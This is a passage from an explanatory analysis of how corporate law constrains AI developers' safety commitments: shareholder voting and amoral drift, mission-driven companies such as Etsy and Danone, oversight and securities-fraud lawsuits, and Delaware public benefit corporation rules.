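The AI delay requires much less concern for strangers. Releasing the model immediately saves the company the $10 billion cost of waiting but exposes it to $7.5 billion of expected losses, for a net gain of $2.5 billion. Outsiders would bear $18.5 trillion of the $20 trillion disaster, so the release costs them an expected $92.5 billion. Dividing 2.5 by 92.5 gives about 0.027, so a shareholder who cared even 3 per cent as much about harm to strangers as about profit would vote to wait.

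This makes shareholder voting look promising for very large risks, but only if shareholders get a vote. Hart and Zingales assume that people weigh the damage only when they feel responsible for the decision. Someone who would vote against selling cigarettes to children might happily own tobacco shares if she were never asked to vote.

They therefore want companies to let shareholders vote on broad policy questions, perhaps only if holders of 5 per cent of the shares back a proposal. People who don't want to study every question could buy a fund that promises to vote a particular way. An AI developer's shareholders could decide by such a vote whether the company should have a threshold for pausing development. A vote would work less well for a particular release, since shareholders would need confidential test results and the company might have to decide within days.

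### How a company drifts

Hart and Zingales argue that, without a vote, the stock market can push a company away from what most of its shareholders want. Suppose the company in their pollution example has one share for each dollar of clean profit, so a share is worth $1.00 if the company stays clean and $1.50 if it turns dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers $1.20 a share and announces that, if he gets a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell for $1.10.

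A small shareholder knows her decision almost certainly won't decide whether the bid succeeds, so she doesn't feel responsible for the result. If the bid succeeds, she gets $1.20 by selling now and $1.10 by holding out. If she expects it to fail, she can sell at $1.20 and buy her shares back at $1.00. So she sells, as does everyone else, even if most of them would have voted against the bidder's plans. The bidder then switches to the dirty action and makes 30 cents a share.

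A wealthy environmentalist can't profitably do the reverse. She would have to pay at least $1.50 a share for a dirty company whose shares would be worth $1.00 after she cleaned it up. Takeovers therefore push companies in only one direction, and a board that fears one has reason to abandon its principles before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that US law now largely prevents this kind of takeover. Delaware courts have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Companies also have poison pills, defences that make a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive, so a bidder effectively has to win a vote. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for changes, also need other shareholders' votes. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues anyway, because many directors and fund managers wrongly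 believe that the law requires them to maximize financial value.

That belief has become more important as funds have replaced individual investors. Households owned 80 per cent of publicly traded shares when Friedman wrote his article. By the time Hart and Zingales wrote theirs, households owned only 27 per cent and institutions owned 60 per cent.

US rules also limited what shareholders could propose. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude from its ballot a proposal to desegregate its buses. Three years later, regulators let companies exclude proposals about their "ordinary business", although since the late 1970s they have made an exception for significant questions of policy. Still, Hart and Zingales (2022) describe a dramatic increase in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, including some that may reduce market value.

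Competition doesn't always make drift worse. Suppose a company can sell 100 units that cost $6 each to make by a dirty method and $9 by a clean one. At a price of $12, shareholders who choose the clean method give up $300 of their $600 profit. If competitors push the price down to $7, the clean method would lose money and the company would have to close, but shareholders would give up only the $100 profit they could have made with the dirty method. Hart and Zingales conclude that fierce competition can make people more willing to vote for the clean option.

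The outcome may be different when only two companies compete and the dirty one can take all of its rival's customers. A company that stays clean may then leave the market to a competitor that does more harm. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because someone else would do it anyway. Shareholders of AI developers are more likely to face this situation because only a few companies build the most capable models.

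### Whether AI companies weakened the wrong people

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent amoral drift by reducing their investors' power over the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that they may have been "solving for the wrong variable", because the greater threat came from employees and suppliers who owned a stake in the company's future profits, whom it calls superstakeholders.

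AI startups need scarce engineers and enormous amounts of computing power, and they usually can't pay for both entirely in cash, so they pay partly in shares. An engineer who receives only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, while one with shares has more to gain from a risky strategy that succeeds. Unlike an ordinary investor, she can also damage the company immediately by leaving.

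OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered treating the company's equity as worthless. After Altman returned, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft was both an investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

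The chapter describes its explanation of the episode as partly speculative. Employees may have threatened to leave because they trusted Altman or thought the board had treated him badly, and their shares may have mattered less. But the board could not do without the employees, whatever their motives.

One remedy would be to pay staff more shares if the company meets its safety goals. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. Such awards also typically pay out after about three years, whereas some dangers may take decades to appear. The company could instead pay its staff and suppliers in cash, borrowing the money through low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The threat of dilution would give existing owners a reason to keep the promise, but there may not be enough lenders willing to accept a low return.

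The chapter identifies a real weakness, but giving power back to shareholders wouldn't necessarily fix it. At a company like SpaceX, that power would go to the founder. A founder whose wealth is mostly in one company is in a similar position to the undiversified owner who would save $7.5 billion by waiting but decides to release.

Index funds buy shares in nearly every large company, so they look more like the diversified owners who prefer to delay, but their managers collect only a small part of the benefit. If a fund company charges 0.05 per cent a year and protects $1 billion of its clients' savings by campaigning for a delay, it keeps an extra $500,000 a year in fees. The campaign could easily cost more than that, and competing funds would benefit without paying for it. Many managers may also think their legal duty allows them to consider only financial returns.

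Some of the largest investors in AI startups have reasons to want developers to move faster. Weiss notes that big technology companies often invest for strategic purposes, such as early access to new technology or a larger market for their own products. A company that sells computing power to an AI developer may lose sales during a delay even if its shares in the developer hold their value. It can also pressure the developer by threatening to withhold money or computing power, no matter who controls the board.

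Perhaps directors could protect the public if everyone gave them permission. In August 2019, 181 chief executives made a prominent promise of this kind when they signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large US companies, that committed them to deliver value to all stakeholders. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, and Tallarita examined more than 600 documents from the 128 US public companies that had joined, covering the following two years.

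Almost 100 of these companies updated their governance guidelines after the statement, but hardly any changed how they described their purpose. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals about putting the statement into practice. Every company opposed them, and most said explicitly that signing had not required any change in how they treated stakeholders. Directors commonly received much of their pay in stock, and Bebchuk and Tallarita found none whose pay depended on a goal for workers, customers or anyone else besides shareholders.

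These documents can't show how each company treated its workers, and a company could treat them well without rewriting its bylaws. But Bebchuk and Tallarita's earlier research found a similar pattern in companies' behaviour. Many US states have laws that let directors protect people other than shareholders, but the two researchers found no evidence that companies in those states did so more often (Fortune, 2020). *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* concludes that legislation and regulation are needed to protect stakeholders. An AI developer's promise to run a particular test is more specific than the Roundtable's statement, so a breach is easier to see, but the developer's directors may have no stronger reason to keep the promise.

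### Four missions without a guardian

The online craft marketplace Etsy had an outside certifier but no mission guardian, a person or body without a profit stake that could overrule its investors. Since 2012, B Lab had certified Etsy as a B Corp, a company that meets B Lab's social and environmental standards. B Lab required certified companies in Delaware to become benefit corporations by 2017, but Etsy listed on the stock market in 2015 without converting. Its board could have converted the company before the listing, when existing agreements obliged investors to vote in favour. Hanson Bridgett's *Etsy's IPO* (2015) explained that new stockholders would have the final say after the listing.

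Two years later Etsy's growth had slowed, and a hedge fund with about 2 per cent of its shares publicly called on it to explore a sale (*Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way*, Fortune, 2017). By June Etsy had a new chief executive, Josh Silverman, and was cutting about 230 jobs over the year, or 22 per cent of its workforce (Fortune, 2017). More than 150 people signed a petition asking the board and management to respect the company's ethical mission (*Can do good ethos survive public ownership*, The Christian Science Monitor).

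In November Silverman announced that Etsy would give up its certification, because converting was "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies". In the statement, which EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* reproduces, he also promised that Etsy would publish its progress towards new social goals. Etsy kept some of its aims, but its management now chose the goals and the measures, and B Lab could do nothing more than withdraw the certification.

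Danone, the French food company, went further than Etsy. In June 2020 its shareholders voted to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a French legal status for companies with social and environmental goals. About 99 per cent approved, according to a New York Times report quoted by Econlib. The pandemic then hurt sales, particularly of bottled water, and Danone's share price fell behind its competitors'. The Conversation reported that two investment firms, which together owned less than 6 per cent of the company, called for Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, to be replaced.

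The board first declared its unanimous support for Faber and said he would step down as chief executive once it had found a successor. Two weeks later, in March 2021, it removed him as both chairman and chief executive, according to INSEAD. Danone kept its legal status, so the promise formally survived. But the directors could choose who interpreted it, and they used that power after investors complained about returns.

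The case is weaker evidence about social missions than some of Faber's supporters believed. IMD notes that Bluebell, one of the two firms, objected to how he balanced sustainability against profit, not to the sustainability agenda itself. Wynne-Jones, in *Internal Discord At Danone Helped Ripen Case For Activist Funds, Say Sources*, reports that directors were uneasy about Faber's changes of strategy before the investors intervened. A chief executive without a social mission might also have lost his job over the same results. But shareholders had voted for the mission before they knew what it might cost, so their 99 per cent support was a poor guide to what would happen when profits fell.

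Twitter's shareholders sold a company that had publicly committed to healthier conversation on its service and had a Trust and Safety Council of outside groups to advise it on abuse. In April 2022, Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter for about $44 billion. The board adopted a poison pill and then accepted his offer. When Musk tried to back out, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and its shareholders approved the sale by a large majority in September. Musk took over in October, dismissed about half of the staff within weeks, and dissolved the council in December.

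Hart and Zingales expected a vote to help shareholders protect a company's values from a bidder. Twitter's shareholders voted to accept Musk's offer. Some may have liked his plans, so the vote doesn't prove that they sold against their principles. But it shows that a mission does little to constrain a company after a sale if only the new owner can enforce it.

Google's promise to DeepMind was more directly about AI safety. Google agreed to an ethics board in 2014 but didn't publicly name its members or report any decisions by it. DeepMind's founders later spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, which Google refused in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI research group. As DeepMind's owner, Google held the residual control rights, and the founders' remaining leverage was that they could leave. A seller can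 get stronger protection by writing an independent board's powers into the sale contract, as Ben & Jerry's did with Unilever.

### Voting against a founder

Shareholders who keep their shares can propose that a company examine or change its policies. Most such proposals in the United States are advisory, so directors can legally ignore one even if a majority votes for it. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' extra votes are also enough to defeat a proposal. Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly three fifths of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half at Alphabet.

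A founder's voting control makes the published result of a vote easy to misread. Suppose a founder holds 61 per cent of the votes and opposes a proposal for an outside safety review. If every other shareholder supports it, the proposal loses with 39 per cent. If it receives 20 per cent, it looks like a fringe cause, although just over half of the votes outside the founder's control were in favour. The founder may respond to that majority out of concern for his reputation, but he doesn't have to.

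For years, Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. State governments were more successful. In August 2026, a week into a federal trial over claims that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to addict young users, the company agreed to settle with nearly every state. Schwartz's *Meta to pay $18B, make teen safety changes in states deal* reports that Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day across the two services and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. A parent can lift the two-hour limit, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*.

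Meta's settlement of up to $18 billion includes a separate $1 billion agreement with Texas. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), Meta owes $12.19 billion over ten years under the main agreement, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms. The guaranteed amount averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Four states had been seeking roughly $200 billion at trial. Meta's shares rose about 1 per cent on the day of the settlement, perhaps because investors had feared a much worse outcome.

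The settlement supports part of the case for ordinary governance, since a profit-seeking company changed its products when the alternative became expensive enough. But the pressure came from public officials, years after the shareholder campaigns began and after the alleged harm to children. Some of Meta's concessions also depend on its competitors. It will accept a stricter limit of one hour a day only if YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat do the same and pay the states $5.3 billion.

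## Lawsuits by shareholders

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder may still be able to sue. Two kinds of lawsuit could punish a developer for breaking a safety commitment. In an oversight claim, a shareholder sues the directors in the company's name for ignoring one of its central risks. In a securities-fraud claim, investors sue the company, and often its executives, for misleading them.

### Directors who never asked about safety

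The oversight claim dates from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid roughly $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that news of wrongdoing reaches them. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

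Another Delaware judge, Zurn (2021), wrote in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that a shareholder must allege that the directors either utterly failed to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or had one and consciously ignored it. In both cases the shareholder must allege bad faith, which means the directors knew they were failing in their duty and weren't just careless.

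Most oversight claims fail before anyone testifies. Such a claim belongs to the company, so its directors would normally decide whether to bring it. To take that decision away from them, a shareholder needs detailed facts suggesting that a majority of the directors are likely to be liable themselves. The shareholder cannot just point out that employees broke the law and argue that the board must have known.

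These facts usually have to come from the company's own files. In the 2019 case *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the shareholder got them through a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect company records, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*. Gaps in the records can also help a shareholder, since minutes that never mention safety suggest the board never discussed it. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advises directors to document their safety oversight for this reason. In 2025 Delaware narrowed what shareholders can ordinarily inspect to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so an engineer's email about a skipped test is now harder to get.

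*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015. Three people died, and a total recall brought the company close to bankruptcy, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Managers saw warning signs before the deaths, but the minutes contained no evidence that they told the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only food. According to Justia's *Products Liability Opinion Summaries*, the court did not accept Blue Bell's compliance with some food regulations as a sufficient answer to the claim.

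Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. At this early stage Zurn had to assume the shareholders' account was true, and the case never went to trial.

According to that account, none of the board's five committees was responsible for airplane safety. When the directors approved the 737 MAX in 2011, none of them asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design would be safe. Employees' safety complaints went to an internal review group that had no link to the board. The directors never heard about a 2018 exchange in which an engineer told a manager that he had seen the military shut down operations over far less, and the manager replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization".

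The board changed little after the first crash. Its first call about the crash was optional, and the audit committee discussed it only in five-minute slots that also covered supply chains and legal issues. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay their own investigation. They didn't set up a committee on airplane safety until April, after the second crash.

Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed, and the case settled later that year for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. This was about 0.2 per cent of the company's 2018 revenue. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to give employees a new way to raise concerns. These changes may have helped, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that hold it in place.

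### Whether the claim covers AI safety

Boeing's directors were vulnerable to a shareholder lawsuit because they had barely tried to oversee safety. A board that appoints a safety committee, hears from it every quarter and then approves a risky release is in a much stronger legal position. The threat of an oversight claim can therefore push directors to find out whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, but gives them little reason to choose caution once they know.

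It is also unclear whether directors' duty to monitor risks covers voluntary safety commitments. Regulators set rules for food and aircraft, but Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor risks that involve no breach of law. This caution is reasonable because a judge who knows that a disaster happened may overestimate how foreseeable it was. According to the D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), what counts as mission-critical depends on the company. A company whose only product is a powerful AI model would struggle to argue that the model's safety is not mission-critical.

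Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks verdicts in injury cases can help bring AI safety within the oversight duty. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that harmed a teenager, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that a board can't dismiss a verdict like this as an ordinary business risk. Statutes that make frontier safety frameworks binding would strengthen the argument.

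Alston & Bird (2026) cites a review of 3,048 US companies in which only 245, or about 8 per cent, disclosed any board oversight of AI. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, so the figure is a poor guide to the large developers.

When a safety rule is law, directors may not knowingly make a company break it, even if the profit would exceed the fine. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company where an explosion had killed 29 miners, a Delaware judge wrote that a director can't be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to seek profit illegally. Suppose a statute requires a safety test and sets a $1 million fine for skipping it, while an early release would earn $200 million. A director who approves the release breaches the duty of loyalty. But if nothing goes wrong, the company is still $199 million richer after the fine, and its shareholders have little reason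 to sue and perhaps no loss to recover. If the test is only a voluntary commitment, skipping it doesn't violate the rule against knowingly breaking the law.

### Misleading investors about safety

Investors can sue for securities fraud regardless of what the board was monitoring. They must show that the company made a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement was material (important to a reasonable investor), and that whoever made it knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. They must also show that they bought or sold shares in reliance on the statement and lost money because of what it concealed. When shares trade on a large public market, courts usually presume that the price reflected the statement and that investors relied on the price.

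If a developer sincerely promises in January to test its next model and changes its mind in June, it has broken its promise, but the promise was not a false statement when it was made. Investors have a much better case if the company skips the test and then reports that it ran it. An opinion such as "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is harder to challenge, but it can still be misleading if the speaker doesn't believe it or hides facts that undermine it.

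Gadinis describes how courts have decided which claims about self-driving cars investors can sue over. Tesla had called safety "paramount" and its technology "absurdly safe" and "superhuman". A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that these phrases were puffery, sales talk too vague for an investor to rely on, and an appeals court agreed in December 2025. General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, had claimed that humans were "out of the loop", although remote operators stepped in every four or five miles. In March 2025 a judge allowed investors to sue over that claim because they could test it against the facts, but she dismissed their complaint about the phrase "fully autonomous".

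Settlements have been small by the standards of AI developers. Cerence, which makes voice assistants for cars, paid $30 million in December 2024 to settle claims that it had overstated how widely carmakers used its product. Gadinis lists this as the largest reported settlement of its kind. He expects a suit over Apple's delayed improvements to Siri to show how courts treat promises about future AI features. Such promises are closer to the commitments in a safety framework than Cerence's statements about the use of its product were.

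Injured people and their families have brought suits that concern AI developers' safety decisions more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company overrode its safety team's request for more testing time in order to release a model before a competitor did. By July 2026, OpenAI also faced seven suits in San Francisco over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to Gadinis, OpenAI's system had flagged the shooter's account eight months before the shooting and a safety team had urged the company to tell the authorities, but the company's leaders only deactivated the account. The plaintiffs in these cases are suing over their own injuries, but shareholders could use documents that emerge from such cases.

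### What changed when Anthropic listed

Fraud law also applies to private companies, so it covered Anthropic's dealings with investors before its shares began trading in November 2026. In 2025, US authorities charged the founder of Nate, a private company, with fraud. Nate had raised $42 million for an "AI" shopping app, but contract workers were filling the orders by hand.

Listing added a stricter kind of liability. The company is liable to buyers for any materially false or misleading statement in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read, even if the mistake was honest. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers can recover no more than their loss measured from the offering price, and the company can reduce that amount by showing that something else made the shares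 fall.

A statement's wording affects how easily shareholders could prove it false. In the filing, Anthropic described its legal form as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, which would be hard to disprove. It described the Long-Term Benefit Trust as "intended to operate" independently, which is weaker than a promise that it will. A false statement that the company had completed a particular test would be much riskier.

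A listed company must publish regular reports, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the main ones. But Gadinis finds that companies put most of their detailed information about AI safety in voluntary reports, which these executives don't certify. Fraud law also applies to voluntary reports, so a company can't safely lie in them, but it can often leave AI safety out.

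### One skipped test, two lawsuits

Suppose a listed developer has 1 billion shares worth $200 each, and its framework requires a biological-weapons test before every release. In March the chief executive skips the test to beat a competitor to market. The company then publishes a report saying it ran every required test. In June an attacker uses the model to make a toxin that injures thousands and causes $20 billion in damage. Journalists discover that the company never ran the test, and the shares fall to $170.

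An investor who bought 1,000 shares in April at $200 has a strong fraud claim, since the report was specific and the chief executive knew it was false. She still has to show how much of the $30 per-share fall came from what the company hid. If the court attributes $10 of the fall to that, she can recover up to $10,000. Someone who bought in January and kept his shares recovers nothing, because he didn't rely on the March report when he bought them.

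If investors like her hold 100 million shares, the company owes them up to $1 billion, or $1 for each of its 1 billion shares. The other shareholders pay most of it through their stake in the company. Buyers in this offering could use the stricter prospectus rule only if the prospectus was already false when it took effect, so they couldn't use it just because the company later skipped a test.

The oversight claim depends on what the directors did. If they never asked about safety tests, they look like Boeing's board. If they learned that the chief executive was skipping the test and did nothing, they consciously ignored a warning. If they had a safety committee and the chief executive lied to it, they would probably escape liability, but he might not. The D&O Diary notes that a 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the oversight duty to officers within their own areas of responsibility.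 If the claim succeeds and insurers pay $250 million, the money goes to the company and is worth 25 cents a share.

| In this invented case | Fraud suit | Oversight suit |
|---|---|---|
| Investor who bought in April | Up to $10 a share | 25 cents a share, through the company |
| Investor who bought in January | Nothing | 25 cents a share, through the company |
| People injured in the attack | Nothing | Nothing |

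People injured in an attack would have to sue the developer themselves and prove that it was legally responsible for what the attacker did. In the Boeing case, Zurn acknowledged that the "primary victims" were the dead and their families, but the suit before her concerned Boeing and its stockholders, who had lost billions of dollars.

Now suppose there is no attack, and the early release wins so many customers that the shares rise to $220 and stay there after journalists reveal the skipped test. The chief executive broke the same commitment and told the same lie. But the April investor has made money, so she has no damages to claim, and the company has no obvious loss to recover from its directors. Regulators could still punish the lie, but shareholder lawsuits would not deter a developer from a breach that everyone expects to be profitable, even if it exposed the public to a serious risk.

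### Whether lawsuits teach companies to promise less

A developer that fears these suits could respond by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. The self-driving rulings also give it a reason to prefer vague language, since Tesla's "absurdly safe" carried less legal risk than Cruise's checkable claim. Yet the most useful promise for outsiders is a precise one to run a named test.

US law also gives companies some protection for predictions that they accompany with meaningful warnings. Gadinis argues that this rewards companies for listing more risks. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing and 38 of the more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns in its filing that people may sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing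 lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warns that it can't guarantee adequate safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

These warnings are useful to investors and may well be true, but they also make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic promised safety. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers may have wanted that, but so might anyone trying to sell shares. But courts have let investors sue companies that warned something might happen when it already had, so a general warning about incomplete tests wouldn't protect a developer that had already skipped one.

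A company is better protected if its framework includes a clause allowing revisions. It can then drop a test openly before the release and truthfully report that it followed the current version. Anthropic changed a commitment in roughly this way before it was a listed company. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had not defined the fourth level in the detail it originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

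Public shareholders couldn't have driven that change, because Anthropic had none. Developers evidently have other reasons to loosen commitments, such as competition or a better understanding of the risks. The fear of lawsuits probably affects how they word a commitment more than whether they keep it. Saying nothing also carries some risk, because internal documents can come out in court. In the Los Angeles case, they showed employees describing addiction as a product goal. The objection is still a good argument against relying on fraud suits alone, since they can punish a developer for lying about a test but can't make it promise to run one.

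### Reviewing how the company decided

Gadinis proposes a "social business judgment" standard, under which courts would look at how a company makes its safety decisions. He set out the idea in a working paper, which *Beyond the Corporate Culture Wars* (Gadinis, 2025) summarises, and applied it to AI in *Fortune* in May 2026.

A developer would set its safety policies through a structured process, with expert advice, named decision-makers and written reasons. Senior officers would be accountable for carrying out the policies when a model crosses a danger threshold. The developer would also audit its own compliance and report the results to a board committee with enough independence and expertise to act. Courts would check whether the developer had taken these steps but would still defer to the board's final choice.

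Under the present oversight claim, the directors in the invented case could defend themselves by showing that they had a reporting system and didn't consciously ignore it. Gadinis's standard would also require a record of who could waive the biological-weapons test, which experts they consulted and why they thought a release was acceptable. The standard would apply to important social questions even where no statute required the test. An executive might hesitate to skip the test to beat a competitor by two weeks if he had to sign a document stating that reason.

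Gadinis's main example is Microsoft, where an internal process has reviewed more than 900 sensitive uses of AI and sent the hardest cases to the chief executive. This shows that a large company can run such a system. Gadinis also cites Microsoft's refusal to supply facial recognition for police body cameras, but the number of reviews doesn't show how often a review led the company to give up a profitable product.

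He compares his proposal to the rise of fairness opinions in the 1980s, when boards selling a company began asking a bank to certify that the price was fair. The standard could fail because a developer could probably find experts willing to approve a release, just as boards can usually find a bank willing to approve a deal. Horton (2021), in *Significant Social Policy Issue Exception*, had proposed going further, with an exception to the business judgment rule under which courts would defer less to directors on major social questions. That would make a well-documented bad decision easier to challenge, but judges would have to assess the danger of an AI model themselves.

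Gadinis doesn't say in the *Fortune* essay whether shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, or who else could sue. If only shareholders could sue, the people injured in the June attack would still depend on investors to bring the case, and any money recovered would go to the company.

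## The public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, who cannot sue them merely for endangering the public. In 2013 Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors have to consider the public too. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form, so the strength of that duty matters for their safety commitments.

### What directors have to do

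Delaware's rules for PBCs are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sections 361 to 368. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific benefit to someone other than its stockholders. The benefit can be of almost any kind, from artistic to technological, and reducing a harm also counts.

Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of ...", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* OpenAI's is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", where artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most valuable work better than people. A director could cite either benefit to justify holding back a model because it might help terrorists, or releasing it because it might help find a cure for cancer. Neither stated benefit mentions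 a frontier safety framework, so a company that breaks a promise in its framework doesn't automatically breach its charter.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit, but it doesn't rank them. A board may delay a model for the sake of people it could harm, or it may consider those people, conclude that the risk is small, and release the model without delay.

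A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary company. A director with $500 million in stock can therefore vote for the early release and still count as disinterested.

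Directors who get the balance wrong also face little financial risk. Company charters commonly free directors from paying damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance properly does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. A court might still order the board to reconsider, but the directors would probably not have to pay damages.

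The business judgment rule already lets an ordinary board choose either the delay or the release. Becoming a PBC changes the reasons directors can give for that choice. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that ordinary directors may consider other people only as a means of increasing long-term value for stockholders. PBC directors can openly accept a lower return to protect strangers, though the law rarely requires them to. An explainer on both developers (jeanne-s, 2026) concludes that a stockholder could win a case over the balance only by showing that the directors effectively ignored one of the three interests or made a trade-off no rational person would make.

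### Reporting on the benefit, and giving it up

At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement about its public benefit and the people the company affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of how well the company did. But the board picks the objectives and the standards, and the company doesn't have to publish the statement or have anyone outside check it.

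A developer could set itself the objective of publishing safety research, count 40 papers, and report success. If it had skipped a biological-weapons test during the same two years, those standards would not reveal it. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) reports a similar concern from Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, a well-known PBC. Curtis warned that the form can lead to greenwashing because managers have so much leeway in how they report on themselves.

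Stockholders can also vote to turn a PBC back into an ordinary company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required approval from two thirds of the outstanding stock, but lawmakers repealed the special voting rules in 2020. The vote now takes a simple majority of the outstanding stock, the usual requirement for changing a charter, unless the company sets a higher threshold for itself.

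The change made it easier both to adopt the form and to leave it. Etsy decided in 2017 that converting was too complicated and uncertain; at the time, it would have needed a two-thirds vote. Veeva Systems, a software company that had listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013, converted in 2021 under the easier rule.

Elon Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, but the company had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in August 2025. Nevada has its own statute, so the change didn't test Delaware's voting rule. But the public learned of it more than a year late, which suggests that a private developer can abandon the form with little damage to its reputation.

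### Who can sue

Under section 367, only stockholders who own, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company's stock trades on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 per cent, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million.

This made a huge difference at Anthropic. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, so 2 per cent was worth roughly $19 billion. Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November at $83 each, with about 13.2 billion outstanding after the sale, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The two routes then compared as follows:

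- 2 per cent of the outstanding shares: 0.02 × 13.2 billion = 264 million shares, worth about $22 billion
- $2 million of stock: $2,000,000 ÷ $83 = about 24,100 shares

Before the listing, Anthropic's largest backers were the obvious candidates to sue. The Tech Portal values Amazon's and Google's stakes at more than $100 billion each at the offer price. Both companies do business with Anthropic and would gain little by slowing it down. Now a small foundation, or a few dozen worried engineers who pool their shares, could meet the requirement.

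The number of shares needed depends on the share price on the day of the suit, when the $2 million test applies. If a scandal cut the price to $50, the group would need 40,000 shares, so 24,100 would not be enough. A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must also have owned shares when the directors made the decision she objects to. A campaigner therefore can't wait for a bad release before buying her first shares, but she could hold a few beforehand and buy the rest later.

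A stockholder who meets the threshold still has little reason to sue. Suppose she spends $3 million on legal fees and wins an order that delays a release. Her $2 million of stock may fall in value, and the people she has protected owe her nothing. Courts can make a company pay a successful stockholder's lawyers, but she would first need to find lawyers willing to risk going unpaid on a nearly untested claim. The threshold does prevent a competitor from buying one share and suing over every release.

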